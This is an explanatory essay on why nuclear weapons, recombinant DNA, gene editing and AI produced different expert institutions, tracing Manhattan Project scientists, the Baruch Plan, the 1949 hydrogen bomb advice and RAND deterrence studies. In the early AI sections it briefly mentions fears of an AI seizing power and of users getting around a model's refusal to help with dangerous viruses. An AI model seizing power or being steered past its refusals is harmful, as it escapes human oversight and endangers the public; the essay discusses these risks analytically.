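# Why dangerous technologies produce ethics fields, arms control communities or strategic studies: nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, gene editing and AI

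## Four technologies and the expert institutions around them

The makers of four technologies warned that their own work could do grave harm. The technologies are nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (genes spliced together from different organisms), heritable gene editing (changes to an embryo, egg or sperm that pass to later generations) and artificial intelligence (AI). Each drew different kinds of experts who made its dangers their work. Nuclear weapons led to strategic studies and an arms control community, recombinant DNA led to laboratory safety committees, heritable gene editing led to ethics summits and commissions, and AI has led to all of these at once.

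"Institutional form" here means the kind of expert body that develops around a technology. The form varies widely, which is puzzling because the starting point, a warning from insiders, is so similar.

### The makers' warnings

In June 1945, about five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, finished a secret report for the government, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of "a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not suspect. They claimed no authority over international policy and wanted "statesmen and international lawyers" to study how to control the weapon.

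Biologists did something similar in July 1974, but in public. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee to oversee research on the hazards and write guidelines.

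Four decades later, Paul Berg and David Baltimore signed another warning, on gene editing, with Jennifer Doudna, one of the technique's inventors. In *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015), they now asked for forums in which scientists and bioethicists would inform the public, and wanted to discourage any clinical attempt to alter the human germ line while that discussion went on.

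In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* lists controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and transparency rules as remedies.

So the same two biologists asked for different kinds of expert at different times. Such requests also don't determine which experts become prominent. The physicists of 1945 wanted statesmen and lawyers, but by the late 1950s the best-known thinkers on the bomb included economists and mathematicians, many of whom had never worked on one. Scholars disagree about whether these outcomes depend on the technology, on who arrived first or on who paid.

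### What they had built

A fission weapon releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, usually those of uranium-235 or plutonium-239. When a neutron splits a nucleus, more neutrons are released and split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which keeps going only above a critical mass of material. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* (2016) explains, the Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another to exceed the critical mass, while modern designs use explosives to squeeze a single sphere until it is dense enough to sustain the reaction. Franck and colleagues expected that within ten years one bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. They feared surprise attack and an arms race, and did not think science could promise a technical defence.

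Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have assembled from separate sources. Enzymes cut the strands and leave ends that stick together. Researchers join the piece they want to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and a bacterium copies the combined DNA as it multiplies. They usually used *E. coli*, which raised concern because strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. Berg and colleagues feared that genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, or pieces of cancer-causing viruses, might spread through human, animal or plant populations. They conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

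CRISPR-Cas9 is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Bacteria use the natural version against viruses. In 2012 Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published a simplified version with two parts, a guide RNA whose sequence matches the target and Cas9, a protein that makes the cut. Researchers use the cell's repair of the break to rewrite the gene, as the Nobel Prize's *Genetic scissors* (2020) describes. Changes to most cells of the body affect only the patient, but changes to an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to descendants. Baltimore and colleagues listed cuts in the wrong place and correct cuts with unintended effects as risks, and also recorded a public fear of a "slippery slope" from curing disease to more troubling uses.

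Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Developers tune those values by training the model first to predict vast amounts of text and other data, and then by rewarding it for good answers and finished tasks. Nobody programs the resulting abilities line by line, so developers have to discover many of them by testing. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most new code at the leading AI developers. According to Semafor, Amodei fears an AI that itself seizes power, autocratic states that use AI for repression, and individuals who use it to make biological weapons. These are very different problems. A laboratory test might catch a model that helps with a weapon,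 but it can do little to stop a government that is using its model as intended.

### Four questions about a dangerous technology

The easiest way to tell the institutional forms apart is by the question that their members try to answer.

An ethics field is a profession of scholars and committees that uses moral principles to judge whether and how people may use a technology. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain is a typical body. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* lists its 2016 report on genome editing as one of seven especially influential reports. Such bodies mostly advise. No global treaty deals specifically with genome editing, according to *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing*. Summit statements and expert reports therefore take the place of one, but they have force only where national authorities adopt them.

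*Can we do it without accident?* A safety regime consists of technical rules, tests and committees that try to prevent harm while the work goes on. People who write safety rules have usually accepted that the work will continue. The participants in the 1975 Asilomar Conference on recombinant DNA wrote in their summary statement that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. The typical body is the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that legislators proposed various legal controls in the 1970s, but none became law. That left self-regulation, in which researchers write and apply the rules for their own work. The rules had some force because the NIH was also the patron, meaning whoever pays for or commissions the work or the advice, and could withhold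 grants. The nearest AI equivalent is the government safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes these institutes as bodies of technical staff and reports that the American and British ones hired some of the field's most influential researchers.

Strategic studies examines how states use, threaten or withhold force. Scholars, most of them civilians, developed it after 1945, and much of their work concerned deterrence, which means preventing an action by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain. The standard example is the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began with US Air Force money. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician and logician there, studied how vulnerable American bombers were. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the influence of that work in passing. Strategists generally take the weapon and the rival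 as given and try to work out how to prevail or deter.

Arms control is cooperation between rivals to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It need not reduce weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, restricted only defences against missiles. Disarmament, which treats the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself, has had its own movement. The Pugwash Conferences, a typical arms control body, have brought together scientists from rival states since 1957.

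A frontier model that could help its user design a dangerous virus would raise all four questions. An ethicist would ask whether a company may release it, given who would bear the risk. A safety researcher would test whether the model refuses such requests and how easily a user can get around the refusal. A strategist would ask what a government should do if its rival gets such a model first. An arms controller would ask whether both governments would accept a limit, and how either could check on the other. People already apply the older questions to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from deterrence to domestic safety rules, even though a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device and AI has uses across the economy.

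In practice the forms overlap, and the same person may work in more than one. A question can also belong to none of them. Baltimore and colleagues pointed out that regulators in some countries consider only whether a treatment is safe and effective. An embryo edit could pass both tests and still leave open whether anyone ought to make it. They wrote that "another venue is needed" for that question.

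### Epistemic communities and jurisdictions

How does a group of experts come to matter to a government? The political scientist Peter Haas offered an influential answer. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy there requires. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share:

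- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would change it;
- criteria for deciding what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain.

Experts' influence starts with uncertainty. A government may be unable to estimate the consequences of its choices, or its success may depend on what other states choose. It then needs raw data less than it needs someone to explain how the process works and what is likely to follow from each course of action. Whoever explains this shapes how the government sees its own interests. If the experts gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their outlook can last long after the original crisis. Haas gave the avoidance of nuclear destruction as an example, and the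 same journal issue included Adler's study of American arms controllers.

The concept of epistemic communities has had critics since its inception, as *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023) notes. Haas himself granted that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can do, and one study in the collection found that experts could agree only outside politically contested areas. Scholars also dispute what makes a community strong, and the political scientist Mai'a Cross puts internal coherence ahead of expertise alone. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) argued that AI researchers largely meet Cross's conditions for influence, such as access to decision-makers and early entry into the debate, but it also recorded doubts about whether the experts on military AI were coherent enough to repeat what the arms controllers had done.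 An ethnography of the AI safety community by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), found that close networks and shared jargon gave the group influence but also created a risk of intellectual monoculture.

Haas's account explains why a government listens to a group better than it explains why the government chooses that group over another. The sociologist Andrew Abbott's idea of jurisdiction is more useful for explaining that choice. *The System of Professions* (1988) treats professions as competitors for the accepted right to define a problem and decide it. A new technology can create problems over which no profession has jurisdiction, or weaken the jurisdiction a profession already has. Sometimes a newcomer takes over the whole jurisdiction, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, and sometimes rivals divide it, as lawyers and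 accountants did. Abstract knowledge allows a profession to expand because its members can use a general theory to present an unfamiliar problem as a case of something they already understand. For example, a bargaining theorist can treat a missile crisis as a bargain, and a bioethicist can treat an edited embryo as a patient who never consented.

In this light, a warning is also a bid for jurisdiction. In 1974 the biologists described the danger as a biohazard, which biologists know how to assess, and asked for a committee at the agency that funded them. Doudna and George Church, who both signed the 2015 warning, had cofounded gene editing companies, and Amodei runs an AI company. None of this makes the warnings insincere, but how people describe a danger helps decide who seems competent to handle it. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also called *The system of professions*, notes that his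 model can show where professions will compete but cannot predict who will win.

### How to judge what an expert body achieved

The simplest test is whether a body met its stated aims. The 1974 letter did very well by this standard. It called for a pause, a committee and an international meeting, and all three had come about by the end of February 1975.

Experts' aims can be narrow, though, so it also matters which questions they left out. The Asilomar Conference statement sorts experiments by how dangerous an escaped organism might be. It contains nothing about biological weapons or altering human beings, although the new techniques were relevant to both. Such an omission is less serious if another body takes up the question, and a group may be able to agree only because its agenda is narrow.

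The most important test of an expert body is whether it prevented harm, but this is also the hardest test to apply. The National Library of Medicine calls the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA an effective way to avoid potential problems, but it also reports that within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. If they were, the absence of an epidemic is weak evidence that the guidelines worked. The guidelines do seem to have calmed the public and let research continue, which was an achievement even if they prevented no harm.

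Nuclear weapons present the same difficulty on a larger scale. No state has used one in war since 1945, which could be due to deterrence, arms control, ordinary caution or luck. It is hard even to say why the number of warheads fell. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the peak at over 60,000 in the mid-1980s, and its recent estimates for each country add up to roughly 12,300. It credits leaders and advocates for the decline, but the Cold War also ended over the same period.

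As a partial remedy, Haas suggested comparing policymakers' beliefs and behaviour in one country over time, and comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. This should work fairly well for laboratory rules or embryo laws, which vary from place to place. It works much less well for a nuclear war or a loss of control over AI, because a disaster on that scale might leave no unaffected country for comparison.

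## Physicists and the failed plan for international control, 1939–1949

Physicists tried to deal with the atomic bomb's dangers years before any profession existed to do so. Between 1939 and 1946 they tried secrecy, private appeals to officials, public lobbying and a detailed plan for international ownership. In October 1949 a few of them, as official advisers, told the US government that building the hydrogen bomb would be wrong.

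### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew of a nuclear process that could produce one. In January 1939 he learned that uranium nuclei could split. If each split released more than one neutron, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was working on the same problem. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he suggested physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if the extra neutrons were found.

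Szilard's colleagues disliked the idea of secrecy. According to Physics Today (1976), even the scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries thought that secrecy would corrupt science. Enrico Fermi, who was studying fission alongside Szilard at Columbia University, also opposed it. Joliot's group published its neutron results that spring.

Szilard had more luck in 1940, when a senior colleague agreed not to publish a measurement that physicists at Columbia had made of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. That figure determines whether a reactor can use graphite to slow neutrons down. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and gave up on a cheap material that would have worked.

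In a case study announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace later checked the popular story that Szilard foresaw the danger and successfully reduced it. As Hatz summarises it, Grace found limited or ambiguous success at best. The campaign probably encouraged later censorship and made physicists think harder about how others might use their work. But secrecy didn't keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Szilard was also urging the American government to speed up uranium research, so he wanted secrecy partly to win a race with Germany.

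### The Franck Report and the scientists' movement

By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and some of the scientists began to worry about what their own government would do. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman.

The Franck Report followed in June. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed first showing the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued mainly on practical grounds that a country that had used the bomb without warning would struggle to convince others that it could be trusted to help ban such weapons. Days later a panel of four physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in the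 political and military questions. The physicists therefore disagreed about whether these questions were theirs to judge.

The bombing of Hiroshima made the Manhattan Project's scientists famous. Late in 1945, scientists from the project's sites formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, to lobby in Washington. In Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, who had signed the Franck Report, and Hyman Goldsmith founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn the public. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the scientists' new status won international control a hearing in the press and in government.

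The movement spent most of its effort, though, on the fight over who would control atomic energy within the United States. A bill backed by the military would have given the armed forces a large say. Most of the younger scientists opposed it, while Oppenheimer and other senior figures supported it. The younger scientists largely won, and in August 1946 Truman signed a law that created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that scientists gave this fight far more effort and thought than they gave to the plans for international control.

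### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to prepare for talks at a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired them. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric.

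Like most people, the consultants began with the idea of a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. After seven weeks of study, they unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*). Much of the process for producing nuclear power from mined uranium is the same as the process for making a bomb. If nations could lawfully do everything short of making a weapon, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for.

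They doubted that anyone could do this job. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists wouldn't want to spend their careers auditing. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were watching, and they couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Suspicion would make this worse, because a government that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

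The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations altogether. They called an activity dangerous if it went a long way towards solving any of three problems: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making these into weapons. On that test they listed:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
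- enriching uranium-235;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all four activities itself. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and eventually operate some kinds of power reactor, under licence.

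International ownership would have made cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority's engineers would also be at the forefront of the field, so they would know what to look for. The task of detecting violations was also limited, because the consultants were confident that no other natural material could replace uranium as the starting point for a chain reaction.

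They also planned for the possibility that the scheme would collapse. The Authority could never defend a plant against the country where it was located, so they wanted plants and stockpiles spread among nations. If one government seized those on its territory, others would have similar facilities on theirs. The plan for cooperation thus already included a rough kind of deterrence.

The weakest technical point was "denaturing", which meant treating fissionable material so that reactors could burn it but bomb makers could not readily use it. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the treatment. Zaidi and Dafoe go further, noting that denaturing cannot make material safe from military use, although people then believed it could.

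The report contains very little moral argument. The consultants took for granted that the world should prevent atomic war, and wrote about incentives, staffing and how much warning each arrangement would give.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, kept the Authority but changed the terms attached to it.

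Baruch's largest change was to propose fixed penalties for listed offences, such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Acheson's consultants had relied on early warning, after which other nations could respond as they saw fit. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch insisted on removing the veto in such cases, so that no country could use it to protect itself after breaking the agreement.

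Baruch was also more explicit about when the United States would disarm. In the letter that forwarded the consultants' report, Acheson's committee had written that American bomb production must stop at some stage, but left the timing to the government. Baruch said the United States would stop production and give up its existing bombs only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the plan made a survey of Soviet uranium one of the first steps, so the Americans could have learned what they wanted to know and then abandoned the plan.

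Baruch told the delegates that they faced a problem "more of ethics than of physics". His remedy was law enforcement.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

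### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Documents from his files, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he was more flexible in public than this suggests. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But he may only have wanted a respectable alternative to the American plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

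Other critics blame Washington. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union held just two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Many American officials were lukewarm about international control. They wanted the bomb to offset Soviet armies in Europe and expected the United States to be the only country with one for years. Delegates privately called Baruch's attack on the veto "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

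Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for deeper reasons than either side's tactics. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival, and any sequence of steps would have favoured one side at first. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

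The evidence about Stalin is the strongest, although Gromyko's remark is a late recollection. Baruch's changes probably affected which side looked unreasonable more than they affected the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe point out, for example, that the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, and no vote could change that.

### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

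The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". It would use a fission bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. The committee gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on atomic weapons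 for the battlefield.

The members gave their reasons in two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed the majority annex. They argued that the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage, that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the United States should never build it. Most of their reasons concerned consequences. They thought that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Russians did use such a weapon, the existing stock of atomic bombs would be about as effective for reprisal as the new bomb. They also thought the United States could set an example of limits on total war by holding back.

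Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language in the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the world that starting its development was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles". But their policy was more conditional. They wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge against such weapons, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. Fermi testified in 1954 that his aim had been to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

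### Why Truman overrode the advice

The commissioners normally settled questions about new weapons themselves, after consulting the Defense Department. The Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that this time they told Truman they could not finally resolve the matter. The military leadership favored the bomb. In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it folly to argue whether one weapon was more immoral than another, since war itself was immoral. On 31 January Truman met his three senior advisers on the question for only a few minutes. By one official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said the United States therefore had no choice.

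Both annexes were weak on that question. Even if the weapon was evil in itself, it was unclear what the United States should do once a rival had one. The committee's answer was to retaliate with ordinary atomic bombs, but this was a military judgement, and the military disagreed. Truman could therefore overrule the scientists without disputing that the weapon was terrible.

Events did not settle who was right. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The majority had thought the Soviet Union might need more than a decade to build one, but it tested a comparable bomb well within that time, in November 1955. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have shown restraint if the United States had. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct.

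The advice later hurt Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee. When the government reviewed his security clearance in 1954, its charges included opposing the hydrogen bomb "on moral grounds". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that the lawyer presenting the case read him the majority's sentence that a super bomb should never be produced, and that Oppenheimer had to agree he had opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed one. Rabi protested to the hearing board that if the government no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, it could simply stop consulting him. The commission still refused to restore his clearance.

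Oppenheimer had powerful enemies, and the charges covered much else, including his past links with communists, so the annex alone did not ruin him. But other advisers could see that it had been used against him. A scientist who thought a weapon was wrong now had good reason to tell the government instead that it was too expensive or wouldn't work.

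## Strategic studies and nuclear deterrence, from 1946

The physicists had tried to end national control of the bomb and to stop the next one from being built. From 1946, other civilians, few of whom had commanded troops, planned for a world in which states kept their nuclear weapons.

### Bernard Brodie's argument

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, within days he stopped working on sea power and started a book on nuclear strategy, *The Absolute Weapon*. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors because it depended on surprise and terror. In the book's best-known chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A country that expected to lose its own cities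 would gain little by destroying its enemy's a few hours earlier. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack.

Brodie concluded that the first step in American security was to guarantee retaliation in kind. He wrote that the main purpose of the military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

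He did not much mind whether national or international forces provided the guarantee. He also saw that it could fail, for example because one bomb on Washington might throw the response into confusion. But he did not work out in any detail whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack.

Three years later Brodie called for a science of strategy, modelled on economics. The political scientist Richard Betts describes that appeal in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* (1997), a defence of the field. Brodie thought officers were too absorbed in tactics and technology to think about strategy, and relied on slogans such as "economy of force". He wanted analysts to ask what each extra dollar would buy.

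The bomb helped civilians make this case because it made military experience less relevant. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst of the 1960s, reportedly told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The remark was arrogant, but civilians did win jurisdiction by arguing that officers had no more experience of nuclear war than they did.

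### The Air Force and RAND

During the Second World War, scientists had shown that they could improve military tactics without inventing anything. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes how British aircrews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because the average German submarine had time to dive that far before the attack. But a submarine at that depth was out of sight, so the crews usually missed it. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett and his colleagues found that crews could hit submarines they surprised near the surface, and recommended a setting of 25 feet. After the change, captured Germans thought the British had a new explosive.

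General Henry Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces, feared that such people would go back to universities and industry when the war ended. At a lunch in the autumn of 1945, he pledged $10 million of leftover research money to a new group at the Douglas Aircraft Company in California. The group, called RAND for "research and development", became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. The Air Force remained its main client for many years.

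RAND began with engineers, physicists and mathematicians. The mathematicians were keen on game theory, which analyses choices whose results depend on what others choose. In an arms race, for example, two rivals may both be better off if both stop building, yet each keeps building for fear that the other will cheat. To apply the theory to real conflicts, the mathematicians had to know how much each side valued each outcome, which was outside their expertise. John Williams, who ran the mathematics division, therefore persuaded RAND to add divisions for economics and social science. Game theory can also explain why two rivals might both want a treaty with reliable inspection, so American Heritage goes too far in calling it a perfect intellectual rationale for the Cold War.

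The Air Force was a generous patron. According to RAND (1996), its founders believed that staff would do their best work with access to the Air Force at every level and as much freedom as possible to choose their research. But *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (Wohlstetter 1958) advised that a good analysis should start and end with the Air Force's objectives, although the analyst might refine them along the way. Analysts were therefore much freer to criticize how the Air Force pursued its aims than to say that the aims were wrong.

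### Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how it should base its nuclear bombers overseas. Albert Wohlstetter at first thought this was a dull logistics problem. Most of the force would consist of B-47s, which could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, but the Soviet industrial heartland was at least 3,300 miles from bases in the United States. The Air Force planned to keep the bombers on about 30 bases at home and move them to about 70 overseas bases once war began.

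In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and two colleagues asked instead which system of bases would leave the United States with the most striking power if the Soviet Union attacked its bombers. They judged each location by its distance from Soviet targets, from good entry points into Soviet defences, from supplies in the United States, and from the airfields where a Soviet attack would start. A base near the Soviet Union was close to targets and entry points, but it was also close to the airfields from which it could be attacked.

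They then compared four arrangements. Bombers could fight from bases close to the Soviet Union, from overseas bases further back, from the United States with refuelling in the air by tanker aircraft, or from the United States with refuelling stops at overseas airfields.

Overseas operating bases were too vulnerable because crews would have too little warning to fly their aircraft to safety, and a small number of atomic bombs could destroy most of the force there. Bombers at home were also in danger. A surprise Soviet strike with 120 bombs could destroy an estimated 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if warning was inadequate, but less than 20 per cent if the crews had time to leave.

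Refuelling in the air avoided foreign bases but was expensive. Using tankers to extend the B-47's reach from 1,750 to 3,600 miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles raised the cost tenfold. An air-refuelled campaign against 80 per cent of the chosen Soviet industrial targets would cost more than three times as much as one that refuelled on the ground. The team therefore recommended the fourth arrangement, in which bombers would be based in the United States and land overseas only briefly, so an attacker would rarely catch them there. Equipping and supporting a refuelling base would add only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing.

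Many officers resisted the idea at first, and the team spent months giving briefings. By late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion and had begun to plan the change. The team's final report calls the old plan the "formerly programmed" system and states that the Air Force was already moving towards the preferred one. The study therefore probably hastened and shaped a change that the growing Soviet stockpile would have encouraged anyway.

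A second study, RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), extended the argument to missiles and to the whole American force. It concluded that building more bombers would not deter an attack if the enemy could destroy them on the ground. The staff proposed about fifty measures, such as better radar, shelters and spare airfields, costing roughly 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence. They offered no opinion on how large the force should be.

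Both studies estimated what the Soviet Union could do rather than what it wanted. This was prudent for a planner but could make the danger seem more imminent than it was. By late 1961, for example, American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than many officials had feared.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

The public learned of this work mainly through Wohlstetter's (1958) *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which argued, against the common belief, that nuclear weapons do not deter automatically. One journalist had written that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack, even if all ten sat in strong shelters at different places. In his view, deterrence required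 the ability to "strike second". A force had to operate safely in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy the target.

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire all 100 to attack every silo, and destroys about 80. The attacker then has no missiles left, and its victim has about 20.

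If every missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can send two at each silo, which takes 200 warheads, or 67 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, a chance of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the attacker destroys about 96 silos.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker's remaining missiles | Victim's remaining missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
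| One | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Three | 67 | 96 | 33 | 4 |

In both cases the two sides started with equal numbers of missiles, so a missile count is a poor measure of who is safe. The missiles that survive provide second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. In the three-warhead case the victim still has 12 warheads, enough to devastate several cities. Brodie's 1946 argument suggests that this would deter almost anyone. But some strategists of the 1970s, such as Paul Nitze, worried that the victim might not dare to retaliate, because the attacker would still have 99 warheads to use on the victim's cities.

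Crisis stability means that neither side can improve its position by striking first when war seems likely. With one warhead per missile, an attacker disarms itself, so both sides can wait. With three warheads per missile, the side that fires first ends up with 33 missiles against 4, so a side that waits risks being the one left with 4. A government that wanted peace might still fire if it expected its rival to. RAND had described a similar danger for a large but unprotected bomber force, writing of the Soviet Union, "He could win if and only if he struck first."

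The usual remedy is to put missiles on submarines. If each side also had 20 missiles hidden at sea, an attack on silos would not destroy them. The calculation also assumes that each warhead fails independently, which overstates the attacker's chances. A shared design fault could make many warheads fail together, and the first explosion over a silo might destroy the second warhead aimed at it. No country has tested an attack on this scale. The victim could also launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrived, but then a false alarm could start the war.

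### Accidents, war plans and cities

RAND's analysts thought about false alarms. Wohlstetter's team proposed that bombers take off on an uncertain warning and turn back unless they received a definite order to attack, and others at RAND developed the idea of coded locks on nuclear weapons. But accidents were a side issue in deterrence theory. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had been more explicit in print about accidental war than the analysts had.

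The neglect mattered because a second strike requires someone to order it. In the 1970s and 1980s scholars such as John Steinbruner and Bruce Blair examined the headquarters, radars and communications on which that order would depend. As Betts recounts, they found that the practical limits of these systems undermined much of the accepted theory of stability. A country's leaders might have hundreds of safe missiles and still feel pressure to fire early, before they lost the means of commanding them. The warning systems could also fail. In November 1979 a training program made computers at the American air defence headquarters show a massive Soviet attack, but officers checked the sensors and found no sign of one.

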